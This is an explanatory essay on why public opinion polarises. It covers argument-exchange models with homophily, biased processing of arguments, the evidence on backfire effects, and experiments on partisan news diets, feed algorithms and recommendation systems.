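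Speaking had a larger effect in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. The researchers confirmed this in a second experiment with groups of three, where they told one member to either reuse or avoid the others' arguments. Persuasive arguments theory does not easily explain this result, because an argument is not new to the person who made it. Hearing someone else repeat it may make it seem more valid, or the person may just enjoy having it repeated. Like-minded groups can therefore become more extreme even after they run out of new arguments.

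### How a mixed public can split

Most people live among others who hold a variety of opinions. If discussion in mixed groups brings people's opinions closer together, it is puzzling that whole populations ever split into two camps.

Early mathematical models of opinion made this puzzle harder. They assumed that people move towards the average opinion of those they talk to, which leads everyone to agree unless some group is completely cut off. In 1964, the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce two opposed camps instead.

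One explanation for why groups split was that people listen only to those whose opinions are close to their own. This produces separate clusters, but they stay moderate. Mäs and Flache (2013) also show in *Differentiation without Distancing* that the clusters eventually merge if people have even a 1% chance of being influenced by someone outside their usual range.

Another answer was that people move away from the opinions of those they dislike. If they did, they would easily split into two extreme camps, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In one study, expectant mothers who heard a case for breastfeeding from someone of a different skin colour liked the idea less a week later. But the researchers could not tell whether all the mothers had become less keen that week for some other reason.

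Mäs and Flache wanted to know whether a population could split without anyone being repelled by anyone else. They combined persuasive arguments theory with homophily in a computer model. It repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. **Holding arguments.** The argument pool contains a fixed number of arguments for a position, each worth +1, and against it, each worth −1. Each person keeps only S of them in mind at a time.
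2. **Forming an opinion.** A person's opinion is the average value of those arguments: o = (arguments for − arguments against) ÷ S. It runs from −1 to +1.
3. **Choosing a partner.** The computer picks a person i at random, then picks a partner j who is more likely to be someone similar.
4. **Adopting an argument.** The partner passes on one of their arguments at random. Person i adopts it, whether or not it fits their current opinion.
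5. **Forgetting an argument.** If the argument is new to person i, they forget the one that has gone longest without coming up.

The formulas for choosing a partner are:

similarity(i, j) = 1 − |oᵢ − oⱼ| ÷ 2

chance of choosing j = similarity(i, j)ʰ ÷ (sum of similarity(i, k)ʰ over every possible partner k)

The exponent h is the strength of homophily. At h = 0, people are equally likely to talk to anyone. As h rises, people increasingly talk only to those who already agree with them.

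### One choice of partner

Clara, an invented member of this population, holds four arguments for free school lunches and two against, so her opinion is (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33. She has three possible partners:

| Partner | For / against | Opinion | Similarity to Clara | Chance if h = 1 | Chance if h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 / 2 | +0.33 | 1.00 | 50% | 96.2% |
| Emma | 2 / 4 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 33% | 3.8% |
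| Farid | 0 / 6 | −1.00 | 0.33 | 17% | 0.01% |

With weak homophily, Clara talks to someone who leans against the policy half the time. With strong homophily, she almost always talks to David.

Her opinion rises if she learns an argument for the policy and forgets one against it, and falls if the reverse happens. Suppose every argument she hears is new to her and she is equally likely to forget any of her six. With weak homophily, her opinion has a 15% chance of rising and a 37% chance of falling, so she will probably drift towards the middle. With strong homophily, the chances are 22% and 23%.

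Strong homophily therefore removes the pull towards the middle and lets Clara's opinion wander at random, rather than pushing it towards the extreme. Mäs and Flache describe the process as like-minded people reinforcing one another, and David does give Clara more arguments for the policy than against it. But she is also more likely to forget an argument for the policy, because she holds more of them, and the two effects cancel out. If her opinion wanders to +1, she holds only arguments in favour. By then, almost everyone she talks to may be in the same position, so she is unlikely to hear an argument that would bring her back.

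### When the model splits

In one simulation by Mäs and Flache, 100 people all started with five arguments on each side, and therefore with the same neutral opinion. Homophily was very strong (h = 9). After about 10,000 exchanges, opinions had spread fairly evenly across the scale. After 15,000 there were two peaks, and after 30,000 almost everyone was at one extreme or the other, in two camps of about the same size. Models in which people average their opinions cannot produce this split, because averaging identical opinions leaves them unchanged.

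They then simulated populations of 20 people 500 times at each strength of homophily (h) from 0 to 8. Every run below h = 3 ended in consensus. At h = 3, one of the 500 runs ended in a split, and splits became more common as homophily increased. Splits also took longer to form when homophily was weaker, which gave people more time to meet an opponent and share a new argument with their own side.

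*Analytical insights from a model of opinion formation* (Pedraza, Saintier and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the model enough to study it with equations. People meet at random, and the chance that one influences the other is their similarity raised to a power α, which again measures homophily. If α is 0, the distribution of opinions always ends up with a single peak. Pedraza and colleagues call this consensus, though people still differ somewhat. If each person holds five arguments and the population's arguments are evenly split between the two sides, just over 60% of people end up with two or three arguments in favour, and about 6% end up with arguments for only one side.

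The population also splits less easily when each person keeps more arguments in mind. If everyone holds two, any amount of homophily splits the population. In an evenly balanced population, α has to exceed about 0.71 for a split to occur with three arguments each, and about 1.33 with four. With an unlimited number, only consensus is possible. This is because swapping one argument out of thirty barely changes an opinion, so people's opinions wander less, while the pull towards their partners' opinions remains. Adding arguments to the pool would not have the same effect if people still remembered only a handful.

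The equations also show that in Pedraza and colleagues' version of the model, exchanging arguments never changes the population's average opinion, only how far opinions spread. But the experiments that inspired the model found group polarisation, which is a change in that average. To reproduce it, the model would need something the exchange rule leaves out, such as people's tendency to voice arguments that favour their own side.

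### Testing the model with people

Mäs and Flache also tested the idea on real people. In each session, eight participants sat at separate computers and decided where to build a leisure centre between two imaginary towns, A and B. Half of them received two arguments for A and one for B, and the other half received one for A and two for B. Each participant first exchanged messages with the three others who leaned the same way, and then with the four who leaned the other way. Depending on the session, they exchanged only their opinions, only arguments, or both.

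The researchers analysed 96 participants in 12 sessions. This table shows the average change per exchange on their measure of polarisation:

| What participants exchanged | With people who leaned the same way | With people who leaned the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | −0.21 (not significant) | −1.01 |
| Arguments only | +1.71 | −2.75 |
| Both | +1.91 | −2.74 |

Exchanging arguments with like-minded people drove the two sides apart, while exchanging them with opponents brought the sides together. Exchanging opinions without arguments did not drive anyone apart. Meeting opponents did not either, but participants knew nothing about one another that might have made them hostile, such as their party or social group.

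The experiment made polarisation easier than it would be in ordinary life. Everyone who leaned towards A had received the same argument for B, so in the first three exchanges they could learn new arguments only for A. This matches the second row of the school-lunch table, where the arguments for differ and the argument against is the same. Participants could also look back at every argument they had seen, whereas the model relies on people forgetting arguments. Mäs and Flache had to discard six of their 18 sessions because more than one participant in each leaned the wrong way from the start. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to one-sided arguments as the theory predicts, but it does not show how one-sided ordinary conversations are.

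### Why opinions on different issues line up

Political camps usually disagree about many issues at once. In *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment*, Banisch and Olbrich (2018) attribute this to arguments that bear on more than one issue. For example, someone who believes that carbon dioxide emissions are the main cause of global warming has a reason both to oppose coal power and to support renewables.

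In these simulations, each agent believes or rejects a set of factual claims, and its opinion on an issue is the sum of what those beliefs imply for that issue. Agents adopt beliefs only from others whose opinions are close enough to their own. In one simulation, 1,000 agents discussed two issues that shared four arguments, each favouring one side on the first issue and the opposite side on the second. Agents chose whom to listen to based only on opinions about the first issue, but the population split on both. Most agents who ended up on one side of the first issue ended up on the opposite side of the second.

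In another simulation, the agents discussed nuclear power, coal and renewables using five arguments, and they split into three groups. The largest group, with 471 agents, strongly supported renewables and opposed nuclear power and coal. A second group of 359 strongly supported nuclear power and slightly favoured coal. The remaining 170 favoured coal and were neutral about nuclear power and renewables.

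When agents listened to others whose views were fairly far from their own, two camps sometimes formed and then dissolved, because moderates kept passing arguments from one side to the other.

This plausibly explains why people who oppose coal tend to support wind farms. It works less well for Zaller's example of taxes and abortion, because the model links issues only through shared arguments.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

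The models simplify a great deal. They treat all arguments as equally persuasive, and in Mäs and Flache's version, people choose partners based on everyone's opinions, as if they knew what the whole population thought. Some of these simplifications matter little. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, report that a version with only three arguments on each side and a simple cut-off for whom people listen to behaves much the same way.

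The strength of homophily (h) matters far more. Mäs and Flache tried many other settings and never found a stable split when h was below 2. They doubt that homophily among Americans is strong enough to explain the country's divisions over issues such as abortion and the Iraq war. They suggest that people's tendency to disregard opposing arguments may partly explain these divisions, and that personalised search results and social networks may add to homophily.

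The two extreme camps that the models produce are also rare in surveys. Banisch and Shamon used a 2017 survey that asked 1,078 people in Germany about six ways of generating electricity. Most people disliked coal power and liked wind, solar and biomass. Opinions on gas were spread widely around the middle. None of the six split people into the two opposed camps that strong homophily produces in the models. The models also predict consensus under many conditions, so the survey does not refute them. But a theory of how arguments split the public also has to explain why arguments usually don't have that effect.

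The same survey contradicts the assumption that people adopt any argument they hear. Each participant read seven arguments for one of the technologies and seven against it, and then gave their opinion again. Banisch and Shamon's model fitted the changes in opinion better when they assumed biased processing, meaning that people were more likely to accept arguments that agreed with their existing opinions.

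## Why does the same argument convince some people and not others?

The German energy survey suggests that people are more likely to accept an argument that agrees with what they already think. Many psychologists have used this biased processing to explain why debate so rarely settles anything. But people can rate the other side's arguments as worse without becoming more opposed to their conclusions. Researchers call it backfire when an argument does increase someone's opposition to its conclusion. There is very good evidence that people's ratings are biased, but much less evidence that arguments backfire.

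### Biased ratings

In the best-known study of biased ratings, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 Stanford students, half firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not, along with criticisms of both. The students then rated how convincing each study was from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.4 and the other −1.8. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and 0.1.

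People often judge an argument by whether it supports their side, even when they are trying to be fair. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, had 262 students rate arguments about gun control or affirmative action, most of them written by campaign groups and parties. They told the students to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to others. Students with strong views, and those who knew most about politics, still rated their own side's arguments as stronger and put more effort into arguing against the other side's.

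*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues at University College London, 2024) compares the size of this bias with the effect of an argument's quality, which neither earlier experiment does. In the study, 152 Americans rated how true eight political claims were and then rated a 75-word argument about each. Some arguments gave good evidence, some included evidence against their own conclusion, and some appealed to authority, for example by citing President Biden's support for legal abortion. On a six-point scale, people who fully agreed with an argument's conclusion rated it 1.95 points higher than people who fully disagreed. Arguments with good evidence scored 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority.

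The second figure depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments, so these results don't show that beliefs always matter more than quality. People were also about equally good at noticing bad reasoning whether or not they liked the conclusion.

In a later experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of inconsistent arguments that used nearly the same sentences in a different order and reached opposite conclusions. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that left-leaning participants preferred the version with the left-leaning conclusion, and right-leaning participants preferred the other. This is the clearest sign of bias, because both versions contained the same evidence. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* that 840 British adults' ratings of arguments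 about immigration also depended on their existing views.

### Do people move away from arguments they dislike?

Lord, Ross and Lepper thought that biased ratings would move people's opinions further apart. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to it, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable. If that is right, giving both sides the same mixed evidence increases their disagreement.

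This result has two problems. The students estimated how much their own opinions had changed, which people may do badly. Every student also read both studies, so without a control group, the experiment can't show what effect either study had. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate people more extreme, but not often.

When Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online, the 118 participants again gave biased ratings, and the two sides again said they had moved apart. But these people were one group in a larger experiment, which randomly assigned participants to different amounts of evidence for or against the death penalty. When Guess and Coppock compared the groups, both supporters and opponents had moved towards the evidence they read, whether the researchers used people's own estimates of change or compared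 their answers before and after.

Taber and Lodge had criticised the 1979 study for relying on people's own estimates, so they measured opinions with six questions before and after. They reported that opinions hardened, especially among students with strong views and those who knew most about politics. This is better evidence, but like the 1979 study, theirs had no control group.

Coppock concludes from a series of randomised trials that backfire is "rare to nonexistent" and that people on opposite sides change their views in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. Attempts to reproduce earlier reports of backfire have also mostly failed. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting false beliefs could strengthen them among some strongly committed people. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not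 reproduce the effect (recounted in Velez and Liu, 2024, *Confronting Core Issues*).

The critics in Coppock and colleagues' discussion mostly accepted that backfire is uncommon, but they doubted how much follows from that:

- **People may still resist.** Druckman pointed out that Coppock did not measure people's motives or study how they look for information. Little added that in mathematical models, people who want to keep their beliefs usually respond less to evidence, but seldom move away from it. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks Coppock has shown that people are unbiased. Druckman did not think Coppock claimed that.
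- **Real opinion often does not move in parallel.** Sides noted that the two American parties have moved apart on many issues, and suspected that group cues explain much of this. Coppock's book deliberately leaves such cues out. Little saw no contradiction, because partisans may be encountering different information.
- **The shifts are sometimes unequal.** In the flat-tax experiment, for example, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. Coppock's answer, as Sides describes it, is that equal changes in underlying opinion can produce unequal changes in survey answers.

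The scale could plausibly hide some changes in opinion. A Democrat who hates the flat tax may come to hate it a little less and still mark 1 out of 7, because their original opinion was too negative for the scale to record. But this explanation also makes it harder to test the claim that different groups change their views in parallel, since a researcher could blame the scale for almost any unequal shift.

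### Attacking what people care about most

People might respond to arguments only on issues they don't care much about. In most experiments, researchers choose the issues in advance, so a participant may read about the minimum wage without having strong feelings about it. Velez and Liu instead asked each participant to name an issue they cared deeply about and say where they stood. They used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to turn each answer into a survey question and write arguments about the issue. In the first experiment, participants' average certainty about their position was 97 out of 100.

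The five experiments used increasingly hostile arguments:

| Experiment | What participants read | What happened to their position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Short, neutral arguments for it, against it or both | No hardening, and certainty sometimes fell slightly |
| 3 | A civil paragraph against it | Agreement fell by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale |
| 4 | A harsh paragraph against it | Willingness to defend it rose by 0.19 points, and willingness to bear costs for it by 0.18 |
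| 5 | A civil paragraph against it | Willingness to defend it fell by 0.22, with no clear change in willingness to bear costs |
| 5 | A harsh paragraph against it | No clear change in willingness to defend it, but willingness to bear costs rose by 0.20 |

The harsh paragraphs were insulting. In one, a supporter of free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts".

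In the first experiment, people dismissed or disparaged 25% of the arguments when every argument opposed their position, compared with 9% when every argument supported it, but their positions did not harden. In the third experiment, civil disagreement moved politically knowledgeable people the most, although Taber and Lodge's theory predicts that they would resist it most.

Velez and Liu conclude that positions harden only when the argument is vitriolic. Their evidence that vitriolic arguments harden positions is weaker than their evidence that civil ones don't. Most people already gave the highest possible answer on the ordinary scales, so Velez and Liu added measures of defending a position and bearing costs for it in the fourth experiment. Only the fifth experiment therefore compares civil and vitriolic arguments on the same measures. In that experiment, willingness to bear costs rose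 by 0.20 points after vitriolic arguments and 0.09 after civil ones. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the difference could be due to chance. People who have just read an insult may also be more willing to defend a position without holding a more extreme opinion.

Tone may matter less in other settings. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025) tested AI-written counterarguments in Britain and the United States. Ideological and affective polarisation were both somewhat lower when a counterargument came from a supporter of the participant's own party than when it came from anyone else. No other feature of the counterarguments affected either measure. But the researchers measured ideological polarisation with ten general policy questions, which might not detect a change in one cherished position.

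### Two people read the same study

Even people who reason perfectly can favour their own views when they rate evidence, and still move towards the conclusion it supports. Suppose that Grace thinks there is an 80% chance that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate, and Hugo thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a study that finds that the lunches do reduce it. Before reading it, both thought there was a 50% chance that the study was sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and a flawed one gets it half the time, by chance.

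Hugo can imagine 100 cases like this one:

- In 20 of them, lunches work. Ten of the studies are sound and say so, and five of the ten flawed studies say so by luck.
- In the other 80, lunches do not work. The 40 sound studies say that they don't, but 20 of the 40 flawed ones wrongly say that they do.

A study finds that lunches work in 35 of the 100 cases. Lunches really do work in 15 of those 35, or 43%. The study is sound in only 10 of the 35, or 29%. The same calculation for Grace gives very different ratings of the study:

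| | Grace | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that lunches work, before reading | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that lunches work, after reading | 92% | 43% |
| Chance that the study is sound, before reading | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after reading | 62% | 29% |

Hugo now thinks the study is probably flawed and Grace thinks it is probably sound, yet both have become more confident that lunches work. Both tripled their odds, from 4:1 to 12:1 for Grace and from 1:4 to 3:4 for Hugo.

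This is Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise a belief by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false. Sides reports that Coppock thinks it describes people well enough to be useful, because they mostly agree about how likely the evidence would be in each case. Hugo would move away from the study's conclusion only if he thought a positive result was more likely when lunches fail than when they work. He might think so if he believed the researchers were lying. But as Druckman warned, Bayesian theory can fit many different results, so a result that fits it does not prove that people reason this way.

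Biased ratings are therefore not always irrational. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about prior beliefs. However, its 112 participants were asked to rate how well the evidence supported each conclusion, and people who believed the conclusion still gave higher ratings. People can reasonably doubt a study because its result seems unlikely, but it is harder to justify letting that doubt affect their judgement of whether the evidence, if true, would support the conclusion.

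People may give biased ratings because they judge arguments by how well they fit with what they already believe, so such ratings don't show that people are protecting beliefs they want to keep. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) found some evidence that people judge arguments by this fit, and no evidence that could be explained only by people protecting their beliefs.

### Can it be rational to look harder for flaws?

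Grace and Hugo read the study equally carefully, but real people often don't. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that when an argument conflicts with people's beliefs, they examine it for longer and try harder to refute it.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that it makes sense to check surprising claims more carefully than unsurprising ones, but that doing so can still drive people apart (MIT News, *How do reasonable people disagree?*). Someone who finds a flaw in a study has a clear reason to discount it, while someone who finds none is less sure what to conclude, because the study may be sound or they may have missed the flaw.

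Suppose that half of all studies are seriously flawed and Hugo can spot half of the flawed ones. If he checks 100 studies, he will find flaws in 25 and none in the other 75, of which 50 are sound. He should now be 67% confident that each of the 75 is sound, up from 50%. This offsets his loss of confidence in the 25, so his average confidence in the 100 studies remains 50%, and checking them should not make him more sceptical overall.

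But Hugo may not know how good he is at spotting flaws. If so, and he stays 50% confident whenever he finds none, his average confidence falls to 37.5%. If he checks for flaws only in studies that favour free lunches, and Grace only in studies that don't, their views will diverge even if they read all the same studies.

Dorst also ran an online experiment in which 250 people saw incomplete strings of letters, only some of which could form a word. People who find a word know that there is one, but people who find nothing can't tell whether they have missed it. MIT News reports that the strings people could not solve strongly polarised how they reacted to further information. This supports Dorst's account of ambiguity, but a word puzzle cannot show that people are rational about politics.

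The main objection is that people should not let their existing beliefs decide how they gather and weigh evidence, a standard Taber and Lodge take from theories of good decision-making. Hugo can predict that his way of reading will make him more opposed to free lunches whether or not they work. He could correct for this by checking the studies he likes as carefully as the ones he dislikes. Dorst answers that it can be rational to be unsure what to conclude after finding no flaw. That is convincing for a single study, but less so for someone who has read fifty and could have noticed the pattern.

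It's also unclear how often this drift happens. Randomised experiments seldom find it, but they may be too short to detect it. People have little time to look for flaws during a survey, and much more over years of following the news.

### How much bias would split a group?

Whether biased processing makes a person more extreme depends on how strong it is. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, estimated its strength from the German energy survey. Their model simplifies the survey's seven arguments on each side to four. A person's opinion (o) is the number of arguments for the technology they accept minus the number against, so it runs from −4 to +4. The chance that they accept a new argument is:

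chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βv))

Here v is how well the argument fits the person's opinion. It equals o for an argument in favour and −o for an argument against. β is the strength of biased processing. If it is 0, people accept half of the new arguments on each side.

When people hear all eight arguments, two things happen. Supporters already accept most of the arguments in favour, so most of the new ones are against, which pulls them towards the middle. But they are also more likely to accept the new arguments in favour, which pushes them outwards. On average, the effect on their opinion is:

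expected shift = 2 tanh(βo ÷ 2) − o ÷ 2

The first term is the push outwards and the second is the pull towards the middle. The push outwards can win only if β is above 0.5. Banisch and Shamon estimated that β was about 0.3 for gas and biomass and about 0.6 for coal, wind and solar. For a moderate supporter with an opinion of +2, the formulas give:

| Strength of bias (β) | Chance of accepting a new argument for | Chance of accepting a new argument against | Expected shift |
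|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 35% | −0.42 |
| 0.6 | 77% | 23% | +0.07 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 8% | +0.67 |

The same evidence could therefore moderate opinions on gas and slightly harden them on coal. Banisch and Shamon speculate that people's beliefs about coal, wind and solar are more settled because the public has debated these sources for longer.

Fairly strong bias is also compatible with parallel persuasion. Suppose that β is 0.6 and that a supporter of coal already accepts three of the four arguments for it and one of the four against, while an opponent accepts the reverse. Both then hear only the four arguments for coal. The supporter has one left to accept, with a 77% chance, so her opinion rises by 0.77 on average. The opponent has three left, each with a 23% chance, so his rises by 0.69. The shifts are similar despite the large bias because the opponent has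 more arguments left to accept. Coppock's results therefore do not rule out biased processing of this kind.

Banisch and Shamon then simulated what happens when people exchange arguments with randomly chosen partners. The results changed greatly as the bias grew:

- **No bias.** The group slowly reached a moderate consensus, which took almost 40,000 rounds in a simulation of 1,078 people.
- **Weak bias (β = 0.4).** Everyone ended up at the same extreme in fewer than 500 rounds.
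- **Strong bias (β above 0.5).** The group could split into two extreme camps. Above 0.8, every simulation did. At 1.2, one split lasted for more than 10,000 rounds before one camp won over the other.

Biased processing alone can therefore split a group, without the homophily that earlier models needed. But the splits were temporary. They lasted only a few hundred rounds even with a bias of 0.8, which is stronger than Banisch and Shamon estimated for any of the six technologies. Their estimates may be too low, because random changes in people's answers can look like moderation. The participants were also volunteers who may not represent the German public.

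The splits became permanent when Banisch and Shamon added homophily (a preference for talking to like-minded people) to their model. Even when people avoided only those at the opposite extreme, splits appeared at weaker levels of bias than without it. Once everyone was at one extreme or the other, the two camps could no longer exchange arguments.

If opposing groups hear the same arguments and respond to them in roughly the same way, the gap between them should stay about the same size. If the gap keeps growing, something else must be widening it. The groups might follow different party leaders, insult each other, or hear different arguments. Even groups that would respond identically to every argument about free lunches will move apart if one hears mostly arguments in favour and the other mostly arguments against.

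## Do people hear different arguments because of their own choices or because of online filtering?

Supporters and opponents of free school lunches might hear different arguments because they follow different news outlets, or because social media platforms show them different posts. Many people blame the platforms for political division. Their case depends on four claims:

1. Feeds and personal choices narrow what people see.
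2. The narrowing removes arguments against their views.
3. Those arguments would have changed their opinions.
4. Without them, the public becomes more polarised.

Most people see more from their own side than from the other, but few see only one side. Getting a lot of news from the other side can change some opinions, but there is much less evidence that modest changes to a feed make people's opinions more or less polarised.

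### How a supporter misses a news story

Suppose an official audit finds that a city's free school lunches cost twice as much as planned. Irene, an invented supporter of the lunches, never hears about it. Several things could explain this:

| Term | What it means | How Irene misses the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan coverage filtering | A news outlet leaves out stories that would hurt its side | Her newspaper supports the lunches and does not report the audit |
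| Selective exposure | People choose sources that agree with them | Another newspaper reports the audit, but she avoids it because it opposes the lunches |
| Online filtering | A platform's ranking or recommendation system selects what a person sees | She follows the other newspaper on Facebook, but its post is too far down her feed for her to reach |
| Filter bubble | Online filtering keeps showing a person content like what they have viewed before | She has clicked on many posts praising the lunches, and now her feed shows her little else about them |
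| Echo chamber | A person hears almost entirely from like-minded people and sources, for whatever reason | Her friends and favourite outlets all support the lunches, and none of them mentions the audit |

Filter bubbles and echo chambers are results, while the other three are possible causes. The cause matters because a fairer ranking system would not help Irene if none of the outlets she follows had reported the audit.

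The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla introduced the term "partisan coverage filtering". They said in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that in 2020 Fox News, a conservative channel, was far less likely than CNN to report Donald Trump's failures in handling the pandemic. CNN, they said, was far less likely than Fox to report his success in getting Israel to normalise relations with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

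### How one-sided is what people see?

More Americans get one-sided news from television than from websites. In *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) used two large panels that recorded what people watched on television and which sites they visited on computers from 2016 to 2019. They called a person's news diet partisan if at least half of their news time in a month went to sources on one political side, counting CNN as left-leaning. By this measure, about 17% of Americans had a partisan diet on television and about 4% had one online. With a threshold of three-quarters, the figures were about 12% and 2.5%.

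Partisan news diets online also seldom lasted. Only 21% of people with a left-leaning diet and 29% of those with a right-leaning one still had it the next month. Television viewers with partisan diets were several times more likely to keep them. But the online data leave out phone use, and they record which sites people visited, not which posts they saw on social media.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50% of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15% from ones that leaned the other way. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and slightly more got less than a quarter from them.

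These figures classify content by who posted it, so a like-minded friend's holiday photos count as like-minded content. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was about politics. Research on other platforms has similar findings. *Consensus or conflict*, a review of studies of recommendation systems, concludes that the evidence fits narrower exposure to other views better than complete isolation from them.

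Even if only a small share of the posts someone sees come from the other side, they may be enough to convey its main arguments in an old debate, because someone who already knows that free lunches cost money learns little from reading it again. Those few posts are more likely to leave out something new, such as the audit.

### Choice or ranking?

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) concluded from Facebook data that people's own choices limited how much opposing news they saw from friends more than Facebook's ranking did. But Levy points out that their data had no random variation in people's news sources (*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, 2020).

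In 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users and randomly offered some of them subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, others subscriptions to up to four conservative ones, and the rest none. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Facebook then showed these subscribers far fewer posts from new outlets that opposed their views than from new outlets that shared them. This is good evidence of online filtering, although Levy thinks the system was probably responding to people's past behaviour.

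People did read opposing news when it reached them. Over the next two weeks, the group offered liberal outlets and the group offered conservative ones visited news sites whose slants differed by 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. People who were determined to avoid the other side would have ignored the new posts.

On X, formerly Twitter, the ranking algorithm showed Democrats slightly more conservative content than they got from the accounts they chose to follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the platform's algorithmic feed with its chronological feed, which showed only posts from accounts the user followed. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share was just over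 half in both feeds. But the algorithm also promoted activists, especially those on the user's own side, and cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11%.

Ranking can also change what people later choose. When the researchers moved people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, more of them began to follow conservative accounts. If they had returned to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from such accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not switched. A feed that seems to reflect someone's choices may therefore partly reflect what an algorithm showed them earlier.

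People may choose a television channel for reasons other than its politics. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) found that about 15% of Americans watch more than eight hours of partisan television a month, mostly on a single partisan channel. More than half of these channels' viewers are independents, weak partisans or supporters of the other party. Broockman and Kalla argue that people get into the habit of watching a channel for its non-political qualities and are exposed to its slant as a result.

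### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

To find out whether missing coverage affects opinions, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN in September 2020. They recruited 763 willing viewers, 92% of whom were Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). They randomly chose 304 to receive $15 an hour, as Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports, and did not pay the other 459 to watch. They quizzed the paid group about CNN's programmes to check that they had watched.

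*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks. Afterwards, they were less likely than the control group to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and more likely to support voting by mail. They also rated Trump about three points lower on a 100-point scale and were more likely to think that Fox would not report it if he did something bad.

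According to *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the published study, people learned about the topics CNN covered and became more moderate on them. Their views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and the researchers found no effect on voting.

Because these viewers had little reason to trust CNN, this is strong evidence that a person's usual news can leave out information that would persuade them. It does not show that the viewers became better informed overall, since CNN also left out stories that hurt its side. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of watching more CNN from that of watching less Fox. Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions.

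A single missing story usually has less effect. Bram, Pierri and Zhang (2024), in *Beyond partisan filters*, tested four stories that one side's media had mostly ignored, using a newsletter whose subscribers had asked for such stories. Three of the stories did not change the minds of the 1,234 participants. The fourth was about the Biden administration's decision to turn back refugees fleeing Cuba by sea, and only 9% of its coverage came from left-leaning outlets. It made Republicans somewhat more willing to welcome the refugees, while Democrats came to see the two parties as closer together on the issue. The change among Republicans was not statistically significant when the analysis included only people who had definitely opened the newsletter.

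### Changing what people see online

In Levy's experiment, offering people Facebook subscriptions to opposing outlets instead of like-minded ones slightly reduced their dislike of the other party. Two months later, the gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other was 0.58 points smaller on a 100-point scale. Levy found no effect on their political opinions.

During the 2020 election, academics worked with Meta on several larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the share of like-minded content in people's Facebook feeds from 54% to 36% for three months. Among 23,377 users, the change had no measurable effect on issue positions, ideological extremity, affective polarisation or five other measures. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Another experiment replaced the algorithmic feeds on both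 platforms with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, people saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

Slanted video recommendations also had little effect on people's opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Some people got two recommendations from each side, while others got three from the same side as the video they had just watched. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose, but the largest clear difference in their opinions was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

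The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations radicalise people by becoming steadily more extreme. Participants who watched increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage ended up with about the same opinions as those who watched videos that stayed at the same level of extremity. Moderates did respond slightly to whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the experiment could detect some persuasion.

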